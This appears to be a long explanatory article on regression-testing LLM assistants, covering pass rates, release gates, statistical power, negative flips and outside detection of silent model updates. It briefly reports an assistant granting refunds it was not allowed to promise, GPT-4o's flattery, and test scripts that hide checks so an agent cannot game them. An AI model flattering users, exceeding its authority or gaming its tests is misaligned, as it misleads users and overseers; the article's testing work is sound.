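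Together, pass@3 and pass^3 also show how failures are spread across tasks. If each of ten tasks succeeds 90% of the time, average pass@3 is 99.9% and average pass^3 is 72.9%. If nine tasks always succeed and one always fails, the average success rate is again 90%, and so are both measures. The second pattern suggests a specific fault that an engineer can look for.

The shop runs each case ten times on the old version and on the update it has withdrawn. These results are invented.

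| Case | Correct result | Old version passes | New version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 45, lost job | Store credit only | 10 | 8 |
| Day 45, bereavement | Store credit only | 10 | 7 |
| Day 31, no hardship | Store credit only | 10 | 10 |
| Day 30, no hardship | Refund | 10 | 10 |
| Day 12, lost job | Refund | 10 | 10 |
| Order lookup fails | Says it cannot check | 9 | 9 |

The overall success rate fell from 98% to 90%, and all the extra failures are in the two cases where a late customer describes hardship. The shop now requires a version to pass all ten attempts at every late request. For the failed lookup, it accepts nine out of ten because the version already in use does no better.

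Song runs each case three to five times and, for safety rules, requires every attempt to succeed. That would be too few attempts to catch the shop's fault reliably with a single case. A version that fails one time in five has a 51% chance of passing three attempts in a row and a 33% chance of passing five. Running several variants partly makes up for this.

A strict pass mark also blocks some good versions. An assistant that follows the rule 99% of the time has a 26% chance of failing at least once in the 30 attempts at late requests. Staff may be tempted to rerun the test until it passes, which replaces pass^k with pass@k. They can avoid this by counting every attempt, including reruns.

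The shop can also move part of the decision out of the model. Song recommends that ordinary software outside the model authorise each action, so the payment tool could block refunds after day 30. A conventional test can check that rule instantly and give the same result every time. The model could still produce a reply that promises a late refund, so the shop needs repeated runs to test its replies.

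Finally, the shop saves the test with the date of the complaint, the identifier of the refund rule, the versions of the model, instructions and grader, and the settings. In Anthropic's example, each test includes its source and the version of the code from which every run starts. The script also deletes the tests from the agent's working copy so that the agent can't find the checks it has to pass.

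### From single tests to a release decision

In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough for a first set. Early changes to a product tend to have large effects, which a small set can detect. Anthropic suggests finding tasks in the checks staff already do by hand, the bug tracker and the support queue, starting with the problems that affect users most. Each task should have a reference solution that passes all the graders, to show that the task can be passed. For the late refund, this could be a reply in which an experienced staff member politely declines and offers store credit.

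The suite also gains capability tasks, such as the return spread over three orders, once the assistant passes them reliably. Anthropic bases its guidance on its own work and its customers', and reports no trial of different starting sizes for the suite. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a similar system at the video-editing company Descript. The system replays tests built from real users' projects and gives results within six hours of a model change.

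A release gate is a rule, set in advance, for deciding whether to release based on test results. Several proposals from 2026 have developers group tests by risk and set a separate pass mark for each group. Chishti and colleagues, for example, suggest that a coding assistant might need to pass 95% of its database tests but every test of output format. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* names six groups, including factual errors, privacy and advice outside the product's purpose. It also scales testing to the size of the change, so a new model provider triggers the full suite, while a small edit to the instructions triggers only part of it.

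Song gives an invented example of why the groups matter. An assistant approves product reviews, and an edit to its instructions raises its overall score from 91% to 93.5% because it sends fewer angry but harmless reviews to human staff. The edit also makes the assistant publish three of the 20 test reviews that contain personal data. The new version would pass a release gate based on the overall score but fail one with a separate pass mark for privacy.

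The published trials offer some support for the idea, though most are small. When Chishti and colleagues compared seven Claude models, database and authentication code stayed mostly stable, but requests for structured output often went wrong. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its answers in unwanted extra data. In *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano (2026) removed important safety constraints from the instructions and tested the change on frozen sets of customer support tickets. The share of replies that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set and 93 on another, and the gate rejected the change, though almost any test would have detected such a large drop. The *Risk-based test framework* has not yet been tested across several organisations.

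In the longest trial, on the marketing assistant, Maiorano ran the gate 38 times over four weeks. It approved 36 versions and rejected two. Both rejected versions had completed 100% of their tasks, but they cited a source in only half of the answers that needed one, and the gate required 80%. Without the separate measure for citations, the gate would have approved both. The rejections came in the first two runs, and the two versions may have shared a fault. The assistant also had no outside customers whose complaints could have confirmed the gate's decisions.

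A gate makes a team's decisions consistent, but it can't make up for having too few tests. Zeloni and colleagues measured how often a gate makes the wrong decision by simulating versions whose quality they knew. Their gate estimates the probability that a new version is worse by more than three percentage points, and if that probability is too high, it sends the version to a person or blocks it. When the new version was five points worse, the gate still approved it in 22% to 35% of simulations, depending on the number of test cases (20 to 200). A simple comparison of pass rates approved it more often, in 29% to 42%, but the gate also held back 24% to 49% of versions that had not changed.

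If a grader breaks down or a record is missing, this gate marks the result "not evaluable" or sends it to a person, and never counts it as a pass. This rule is useful for a suite of any size.

### Keeping the suite in order

If forty customers complain about late refunds and the shop turns each complaint into a test, one fault will dominate the overall score. The shop should group the complaints by cause and keep only those that add something new, such as a different kind of hardship. The platform that Zeloni and colleagues describe flags duplicates and weak cases before it runs any tests.

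Requirements change too. If the shop extends its returns period to 60 days, the day-45 tests will fail an assistant that correctly pays the refund. The shop should move those requests to day 75 and record the new version of the rule. Song allows a team to retire outdated cases after a review, but never to drop a failing case just so a version can pass.

A wrong answer key is harder to notice, because the test passes as long as the fault remains. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted faults in changes to three open-source software projects and had a language model write regression tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Of the tests that required faulty behaviour, 83% to 91% still did so after several later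 changes to the software.

These rates come from planted faults in code that the projects' own tests had missed, so they do not predict how many of a chatbot's tests will be wrong. But the shop could easily make the same mistake. If it had saved the new assistant's replies as the expected answers, its tests would now require refunds on day 45. The shop should take the expected result from the written rule.

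Some answer keys are wrong from the start, so good versions of the model fail. Anthropic describes tasks whose instructions were to reach a certain score but whose grader required the agent to exceed it. Anthropic advises suspecting the task first when a capable model fails it in all 100 of 100 attempts.

A test that always passes may be working correctly, or it may be unable to detect the fault. Maiorano's measure of whether the marketing assistant remembered earlier messages was 100% in all 38 runs, and Maiorano kept it in case a later change broke that feature. The shop can check such a test by deliberately causing the fault. If the late refund test still passes every time after the shop deletes the refund rule from the assistant's instructions, the test is probably faulty.

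The shop can retire a test when the rule or feature it checks is gone, or when another test covers the same fault. If a test has passed for a long time, the shop can keep it but run it less often, perhaps only before major releases. Staff time may matter more than computing time, because each extra test added only about six seconds to Maiorano's runs, but somebody has to read the failures and keep the answer keys up to date. At Anthropic, a dedicated team maintains the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks.

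### Does the suite only look for yesterday's faults?

A test suite built from complaints covers problems the developer already knows about. It would not have helped OpenAI catch GPT-4o's flattery, for which the company had no test. Engineers may also adjust the assistant's instructions until the known cases pass, without improving its responses to similar requests.

Practitioners mostly accept that a regression suite can't find every new kind of fault, and combine it with other methods. Anthropic recommends monitoring live use, reading conversations and running A/B tests. Song compares every live conversation with the situations the suite covers and has experts examine groups of conversations that match none. The *Risk-based test framework* has testers try to provoke failures before users encounter them, and turns successful attacks into regression tests.

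Maiorano argues that adding new cases keeps a team from tailoring its product to the suite. As the marketing assistant's suite grew from 59 to 133 tests, its success rate tended to fall, though never below 91.5%. Maiorano reasons that the rate would have stayed level or risen if the team had been writing tests it knew the assistant would pass. That is a fair point, but the fall shows only that the new tests were harder. The team could still have tuned the assistant to the old ones, and Maiorano acknowledges that separating the effects would take experiments with a fixed set of tests.

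Song's answer is to hide some cases from the people who edit the instructions. Once an engineer looks at a hidden case to investigate a failure, that case moves to the ordinary suite and a new hidden case replaces it. Hidden cases can reveal tuning to the visible ones, but if they are drawn from the same complaints, they will have the same gaps. The shop can fill some of these gaps by starting from the requirement and asking what else the assistant might promise without permission, such as free delivery or a discount on the next order, though no customer has complained about either.

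## How small a decline can a regression test detect?

A test suite can contain the right cases and still miss a decline, because its scores vary by chance. If the online shop's assistant succeeds on 80% of test requests before an update and 77% afterwards, the update may have made it worse, or the drop may be due to chance. The shop can tell which only if it tests enough requests.

### Comparing two success rates

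The shop first has to decide how often it can tolerate a false alarm or a missed drop. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when both versions are equally good, and testers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real drop of a given size, and testers usually aim for 80%. Suppose the shop wants to detect a drop from 80% to 77%.

The old version's score on n randomly chosen requests will typically differ from the true 80% by about √(0.8 × 0.2 / n), the standard error. For 1,000 requests, this is 1.3 percentage points. If the shop tests the new version on a separate random sample, the difference between the scores contains the errors of both, so its standard error is larger, about √(0.32 / n).

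The shop raises an alarm when the scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, because two equally good versions differ by that much only 5% of the time. A real drop of exactly 1.96 standard errors would trigger the alarm only about half the time, since the measured drop is as likely to be too small as too large. For 80% power, the real drop must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total:

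drop = 2.80 × √(0.32 / n)

n = 2.80² × 0.32 / drop²

Detecting a drop of 0.03 takes about 2,800 requests per version. Using the new version's own, slightly larger variance raises this to about 2,940. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a more general formula that also covers repeated attempts at each item.

The shop has 200 stored messages. With separate samples of that size, it could reliably detect only a drop of about 11 points, and it would catch a three-point drop about one time in nine. To detect a drop half as large, it would need four times as many messages.

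A drop of the same size is easier to detect when the old version almost always succeeds, because its score then varies less. Detecting a fall from 99% to 96% takes about 420 requests per version. This is a good reason to keep a regression suite's pass rate near 100%, as Anthropic recommends.

### Running both versions on the same items

The shop can do better by giving both versions the same requests. Items that both versions pass, or both fail, don't help to show which version is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains. Only the items on which they disagree count. Suppose the new version fails 5% of items that the old one passed, and passes 2% that the old one failed. The score still falls by three points, but the variance of the difference on each item is now 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691, which replaces the 0.32 above:

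n = 2.80² × 0.0691 / 0.03² ≈ 600

How much pairing reduces the number of items needed depends on how often the versions disagree. If 10% of items got worse and 7% got better, the shop would need about 1,500 items. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open models on four public benchmarks and found that pairing typically cut the required number of items by a factor of 2.15. The factor ranged from 1.3 to 5.4 across 40 comparisons, so the shop's original example, with a factor of more than four, is more favourable than is typical.

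For a small suite, it is simpler to count the items on which the two versions disagree. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Six disagreements would all go the same way by chance about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). Five would do so about 6% of the time, which is too often to be significant at the 5% level. A suite of 50 items therefore needs at least six new failures, a 12-point fall in its score, to show a significant decline. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models for fairness, makes a similar calculation and finds that if three-quarters of disagreements go one way, testers need about 30 disagreements to detect it reliably. Anthropic's suggestion of 20 to 50 tasks for a first suite makes sense for the large effects it expects early in a product's life, but that is too few to detect a three-point drop reliably.

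These calculations assume that the items are independent. Six rewordings of one late refund request are not independent, because a version that mishandles one will probably mishandle the others. The usual correction multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation between their results. With six rewordings per group and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.5, so 600 items provide as much information as 240 independent ones. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, between two models 6.6 points apart on the MMLU-Pro exam, accounting for the grouping of questions by subject raised the required number from 432 to 13,621.

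Testers often leave out such corrections. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 33%.

A regression test that raises no alarm is weak evidence that nothing got worse. Suppose 3% of the shop's 200 messages go from right to wrong and 3% go from wrong to right. The measured change is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 3.4, so the shop cannot rule out the three-point drop it was worried about. To claim that two versions are equivalent, the shop should decide beforehand how large a decline would matter, then collect enough data for the whole interval to lie within that limit.

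### When an average hides the fault

Averages are especially poor at revealing a severe fault that affects few requests. The routing error behind some of the complaints about Claude in August 2025 at first affected 0.8% of one model's requests. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the answers were, but if the error cut the success rate on those requests from 80% to 30%, the overall rate would fall by 0.008 × 50 = 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that drop with separate samples would take 2.80² × 0.32 / 0.004², or roughly 157,000 requests per version.

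Pairing would reduce this to about 2,000 items if the fault caused all the disagreements. But if chance also changed the results on 2% of items in each direction, the number would rise to about 22,000.

Splitting the results by server makes the fault much easier to detect. On the wrong servers, the success rate is 30% instead of 80%, and about 20 requests from each group are enough to detect that gap. The team would need a random sample of about 2,500 requests to include 20 misrouted ones, but only 20 requests per group if it could send test requests directly to each group of servers.

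To do this, the team must record the server, settings and session type for every request, because it rarely knows in advance which of them matters. For example, the Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning would have stood out in a comparison of sessions with and without an hour's pause. If the test suite contains no sessions with such a pause, adding more items of the usual kind will not reveal the bug.

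Splitting results by subject can also reveal declines. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two small open models, Qwen2.5 and its successor Qwen3, on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points overall, but in law, performance worsened on more questions than it improved on.

### Negative flips

An overall improvement can also hide individual declines. Suppose an update changes 4% of all test items from pass to fail and 6% from fail to pass. The assistant's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, but a customer whose usual request is among the 4% will see only a decline.

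*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that go from right to wrong, which is 4% here. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) added the negative flip impact, which divides that rate by the new version's error rate to give the share of the new version's errors that the old version did not make. Here that is 4 / 18, or 22%. Some later papers instead divide the flips by the number of items the old version got right, which gives 4 / 80, or 5%, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

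Early studies found negative flips even between models of equal quality. Yan and colleagues described two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of images, so replacing one with the other would cause negative flips on about 5.2%. Cai and colleagues found the same effect in programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, where changing the random seed alone made some correct results wrong.

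*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study done at Apple, extended this work to language models fine-tuned separately for each task. Negative flips were more common when the overall gain was smaller. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.2 points and caused negative flips on 10.3% of items. Moving from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised accuracy by 8.3 points and caused negative flips on 3.1%. The two older models had similar accuracy (73% and 70%), so the number of correct answers that could be lost doesn't fully explain the difference. But the two updates also changed different things, so the size of the gain may not be the cause.

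More recent measurements show that the rate varies greatly by task. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared Qwen2.5 with Qwen3, which came out in April 2025. Qwen3 was more accurate on every test.

| Test | Gain in accuracy | Items the old model got right | Of those, newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.1 points | 1,196 | 31 (2.6%) |
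| MATH (harder maths) | 7.5 points | 3,437 | 180 (5.2%) |
| HumanEval (code) | 1.2 points | 125 | 15 (12.0%) |
| MBPP (code) | 2.8 points | 296 | 40 (13.5%) |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | 2.1 points | 1,245 | 365 (29.3%) |

The multiple-choice figure probably overstates the loss of ability. The models had to answer without working through the question, and the old model got fewer than half right, so some of its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses. On GPQA, another multiple-choice test, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the new model missed 41.5% of the questions the old one had answered correctly.

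Commercial models from 2025 and 2026 show negative flips too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but it misgraded 5.7% of the passages that version 3.1 had graded correctly. The effect of an update could also depend on the prompt. On one data set, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini lowered exact agreement from 56% to 36% with one prompt and raised it from 39% to 45% with another. If the shop changes the model that grades its tests, scores may fall even though the assistant hasn't changed.

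A new failure in one component doesn't always turn a right answer into a wrong one. *RAGFlip* (2026) examined updates to the search component that finds documents for a model to read. When a new search method missed a relevant passage that the old one had found, the model's answer went from right to wrong in only 15% to 21% of cases. The model was already answering most of those questions incorrectly before the update.

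### Flips caused by chance

Some items flip between two runs of a suite even when nothing has changed. An item that the assistant passes 80% of the time goes from right to wrong in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of paired runs, and from wrong to right in another 16%.

If every item behaved like this, pairing would not reduce the number of items needed. The two runs would disagree on 32% of items, and the shop would again need about 2,800 to detect a three-point drop. Pairing helps when some items are consistently easy and others consistently hard, because both versions then tend to pass and fail the same ones.

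The shop can measure the effect of chance by running the old version twice. If 4% of items go from right to wrong between those runs, and 5% do so between the old version and the new one, the update probably caused few of the flips. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes this kind of check, with two samples from the same model.

Running each item several times also lets a test detect smaller declines. In an example with invented variances, Miller shows that ten attempts per item instead of one would reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference on 198 questions from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further attempts would help little, because 198 questions may not represent everything users ask. If the shop only wants to know whether the new version does worse on these exact items, more attempts keep making the comparison more precise.

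Cacioli compared single runs of two Llama models at temperature zero with ten attempts per item at a higher temperature. The single runs marked 329 items as changed, but 83 of them (25%) showed no reliable change over the ten attempts. The single runs also missed 179 of the 425 items (42%) that did show a reliable change. Both percentages are uncertain because Cacioli counted a difference of two successes in ten as reliable for every item. An item that a model passes half the time will differ by at least that much in about half of all comparisons, even if nothing has changed. The Qwen results are less uncertain because the typical change there was nine successes in ten.

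Some requests have no single correct answer, so a test can't count correct replies. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) instead compare many replies from each version. They measure how similar the old version's replies are to each other and to the new version's replies, then repeatedly shuffle the version labels to see how large a difference arises by chance. This can show that the replies have changed in meaning, but a person or a grader still has to decide whether they have got worse.

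### False alarms from repeated testing

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to one comparison. If the shop splits its results into 200 groups and runs an independent test on each, it should expect about 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms in each run of the suite if nothing has changed. The chance of getting none is less than one in 10,000. If the groups share items, the average is still ten, but the false alarms tend to come in clusters, which can look like a real fault.

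The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the shop's tests would need a p-value of 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025 or less, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the run to at most 5%. However, each test then needs about 2.6 times as many items to detect the same drop. Kotawala calculates a factor of 2.11 for 40 comparisons.

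Two other methods first sort the tests by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one measured if nothing had changed. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 200, the next with 0.05 / 199, and so on, and stops at the first one above its limit. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's method and never finds fewer regressions. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share of all alarms to 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05 / 200, the second with 2 × 0.05 / 200, and so on, then counts every test up to the last one below its limit as a regression.

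Suppose the shop's five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.02, and no later one falls below its limit. Bonferroni's and Holm's methods count only the first as significant, while Benjamini–Hochberg counts the first four. The shop might use Benjamini–Hochberg to choose which groups an engineer should look at, and a stricter method to decide whether to block a release automatically.

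The shop could also rerun only the groups that raised an alarm. Rerunning them with fresh attempts would reduce ten false alarms to about 0.5 on average. But a real decline with an 80% chance of being detected in each run would have only a 64% chance of being detected in both. The shop needs to set this rule before it sees any results.

Published benchmark rankings have the same problem. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, reanalysed public results for several models. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

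### Testing every day

Developers who monitor a live system often add new results each day and retest all the data collected so far. Each test is another chance of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

If the team knows how many times it will check the results, it can divide the 5% false-alarm risk among those checks. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of hidden biases in language models, did this with O'Brien–Fleming spending, which requires very strong evidence at early checks and close to the usual standard at the last one. With this method, a team can still stop the test early if a fault is severe.

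A team that wants to check results at any time needs a method that limits false alarms however often it looks. In a simple form of this method, the shop starts with an evidence score of 1 and updates it whenever the old and new versions disagree on an item. In the earlier example, five out of seven disagreements were new failures. To look for that pattern, the shop multiplies the score by (5/7) / 0.5 = 1.43 for each new failure and by (2/7) / 0.5 = 0.57 for each new success. If the versions are equally good, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the score will ever reach 20 is at most one in 20. The shop can therefore check the score after every item and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. For a benchmark of 12,032 questions, Kotawala found that a more flexible form of this method required 2.15 times as many items as a single test.

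The score can react slowly if the assistant works well for months and then gets worse, because every run without a decline tends to push it further below 1. Restarting the score each week avoids this, but creates 52 chances a year for a false alarm. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 1,040 keeps the yearly risk of a false alarm to 5%, but the shop then needs more evidence each week before it acts.

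## Can outsiders tell when a served model has changed?

The online shop can compare an old version with a new one only if it knows something has changed, and its provider may not announce every change. Researchers have tried to detect such changes from outside since 2023, when ChatGPT's users were arguing about whether GPT-4 was getting worse.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same tasks, including maths problems, medical exam questions, opinion surveys, sensitive questions, coding and visual puzzles. The result that drew most attention came from an early version of the study. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and only 2.4% in June.

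Every number in that test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score 0%, though neither could do the maths. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a post by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, argued that roughly this had happened. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". The decline disappeared when they tried 500 composite numbers, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023). They concluded that the models only appeared to calculate and were all equally bad at it.

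Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called 98.7% of the numbers composite (the paper prints 99.7%, but its own figures add up to 98.7%), so it did little better than a model that gives the same answer for every number.

GPT-4's March score may not reflect real skill at identifying primes. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's worked answers and found the logic mostly sound. But another answer wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3, which suggests that the model sometimes wrote out the steps without doing the division.

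The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning. Both versions received a prompt to think step by step, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters to about four. In their post, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, which it acquires in a long and expensive first stage of training, from its behaviour in response to a particular prompt. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found no evidence that the model had lost capabilities, only that users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out.

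The coding test supports their distinction. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 for "the code only" on 50 recent problems from the practice site LeetCode and submitted each reply unedited. The pass rate fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which display neatly in a chat window but stop the code from running. With the marks removed, 70% of the June replies passed. With only 50 problems, some of the rise from 52% to 70% may be luck, but the ability to write code had clearly not collapsed. The change would have broken a program that ran the replies directly, but people copying code from a chat window would have had no reason to complain.

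Formatting also produced an apparent improvement. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer but gave it in a format that the software around it could not read.

The critics were probably right about capability, and Chen and colleagues were right that the behaviour had changed a great deal. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of the opinion questions in June than in March. To check that this was not due to chance, they ran each version twice, and the answers differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version.

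The study did not catch a silent update, because OpenAI offered the two versions under separate dated names. A later comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes closer. They tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one model name, though that name was only an alias. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour had reversed. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined at all, and thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

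### Four ways to detect a change

Monitoring a served model with benchmarks is expensive, and average scores can hide changes. Newer methods check only whether the service still produces the same replies with the same probabilities, not how good the replies are.

The most direct method is to collect many replies on two dates and compare them. Suppose the shop asks its model 50 times to choose a number from 1 to 10. If the model chose 7 in 30 replies last month and in only 12 this month, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five such questions to check whether a reseller serves the model it advertises. They compare the reseller's answers with those from the model's official service. One audit takes 250 requests and costs 0.3 to 4.8 cents, and it usually detected a complete swap between any two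 of 16 models. An older method, Model Equality Testing, compares longer replies character by character.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the served model with a trusted copy run on the researchers' own computers, so the test works only for models whose weights are public. The researchers send the service 100 ordinary user prompts, once each, and have the local copy answer each prompt 100 times. They score every reply by how far down the local copy's list of likely tokens the reply's tokens fall, then rank the service's reply to each prompt among the 100 local ones. If the two models are identical, the service's replies are equally likely to land at any rank, so about ten of the 100 should land in the top tenth. If 30 do, the service is probably running something else. Because the prompts look like normal traffic, a dishonest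 provider can't easily spot the test and answer it with the genuine model.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to its top candidates. These values vary between requests because of rounding effects on busy servers, so the researchers average each token's value over several requests and measure how much the averages differ between two periods. A shuffling test like that of Rauba and colleagues then shows whether chance could explain the difference. Almost any change to the weights shifts these probabilities slightly, even when the model's answers stay the same.

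Many services don't reveal probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone by choosing prompts on which the model is almost undecided between two tokens. If d is the difference between the two tokens' scores inside the model and T is the temperature, the model picks the token with the higher score with probability

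p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

When the scores are tied, p is 50% at any temperature. Suppose an update then raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, p rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, p rises to 99%. If one token already led by 3, the answer at this lower temperature would be the same before and after the update, so the prompt couldn't be used to detect the change.

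To find suitable prompts, the researchers send random single tokens three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce more than one answer. They monitor five such prompts with three requests each. If each prompt is still equally likely to produce either of two answers, the chance that every prompt gives the same answer to all three of its requests is 0.25⁵, or about one in 1,000. After an update, most of the prompts start to favor one answer, so that pattern becomes common.

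The costs in dollars below are for hourly checks over a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Smallest change detected | Results on live services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing longer replies | Text | $146 | Removal of about half the weights | Flagged three of four, one because of a missing space |
| Rank-based test | Text and a local copy of the model | 100 requests per test, plus local computing | Some 4-bit compression | Flagged two of the same four |
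| Probabilities of one token | Token probabilities | $0.14 | One step of further training | 37 suspected changes on 189 services in over four months |
| Near-tied prompts | Text, at a very low temperature | $2.20 | One step of further training | 8 changes on 53 services in 23 days |

The sensitivity figures come from small open models that the researchers altered on purpose, and detection was never perfect. Chauvin and colleagues report that with near-tied prompts, a model trained for one step looked more changed than an untouched one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the temperature set to zero, comparing longer replies did better than the table suggests, reaching 88% across all kinds of change for $67 a year, while near-tied prompts reached 90% for $2.20.

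Compression is an important case to test because providers can save money by rounding each weight to fewer bits, which sometimes makes the model worse. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests that went to a compressed copy from none to all. On average over that range, their test detected 4-bit copies in 39% to 64% of trials, depending on the model. For 8-bit copies of two of the three models, the detection rate was about 5%, no higher than it would be for an unchanged model. Hidden instructions that switched off a model's safety behaviour were much easier to detect, with rates of 86% or more.

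Limited access also restricts what outsiders can monitor. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, returned token probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks impossible there but not on OpenAI's own service. The researchers found near-tied prompts on 78% of the 131 inexpensive services they searched. They could not use the method on two services that hid the model's reasoning. The method also loses most of its power on models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose temperature customers can't lower.

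### Changed does not mean worse

An alarm from any of these methods shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether users are worse off. For example, one service in the table left out the space at the start of each reply, so the character-by-character comparison flagged it in every trial. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the share of trials flagged fell to 21%. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could trigger an alarm even when the model was the same. In one of the 37 suspected changes in the 2025 monitoring, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converts tokens to text.

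Nobody has confirmed most of the live detections. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. The researchers had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. Of the 37 detections, 34 involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. The 2026 monitoring has better support, because one of its eight detections matches an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI. The company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one, which may have given some customers better answers.

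A service may have changed even if a monitor detects nothing. A monitor that sent "x" directly to the model would have missed all three of the harness changes that Anthropic blamed for Claude Code's decline in spring 2026. Monitors can also miss rare faults. When the routing error of August 2025 was affecting only 0.8% of requests, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once in five days. A monitor that checks only the first token would also miss a change that shortened replies without affecting that token.

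Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their method as a cheap alarm that triggers a fuller investigation. The shop could run such a check every hour and rerun its regression suite whenever the alarm goes off. It would need saved results from earlier runs for comparison, because it may no longer have access to the old version of the model.

Public trackers try to measure quality directly by running a benchmark every day, which is costly. DailyBench, which Chauvin and colleagues describe, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Testing a coding agent takes far more tokens because each test is a whole programming task rather than an exam question.

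A tracker that gives a coding agent the same tasks every day can show whether the agent still completes them, which change detectors can't. If it runs the public version of the agent, it also tests the instructions and tools around the model. With 50 tasks a day, a single bad day is weak evidence of a decline, but a lower average over several weeks is better evidence if the test has stayed the same.

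Even then, the tracker can't show whether the model, the program or the servers caused the decline. It also measures only the kind of session it runs, so a tracker that never paused a session for an hour would have missed Claude Code's deletion bug. If the tracker's tasks are public, developers may train on them, and the score may hold steady while other work gets worse.

### What providers disclose

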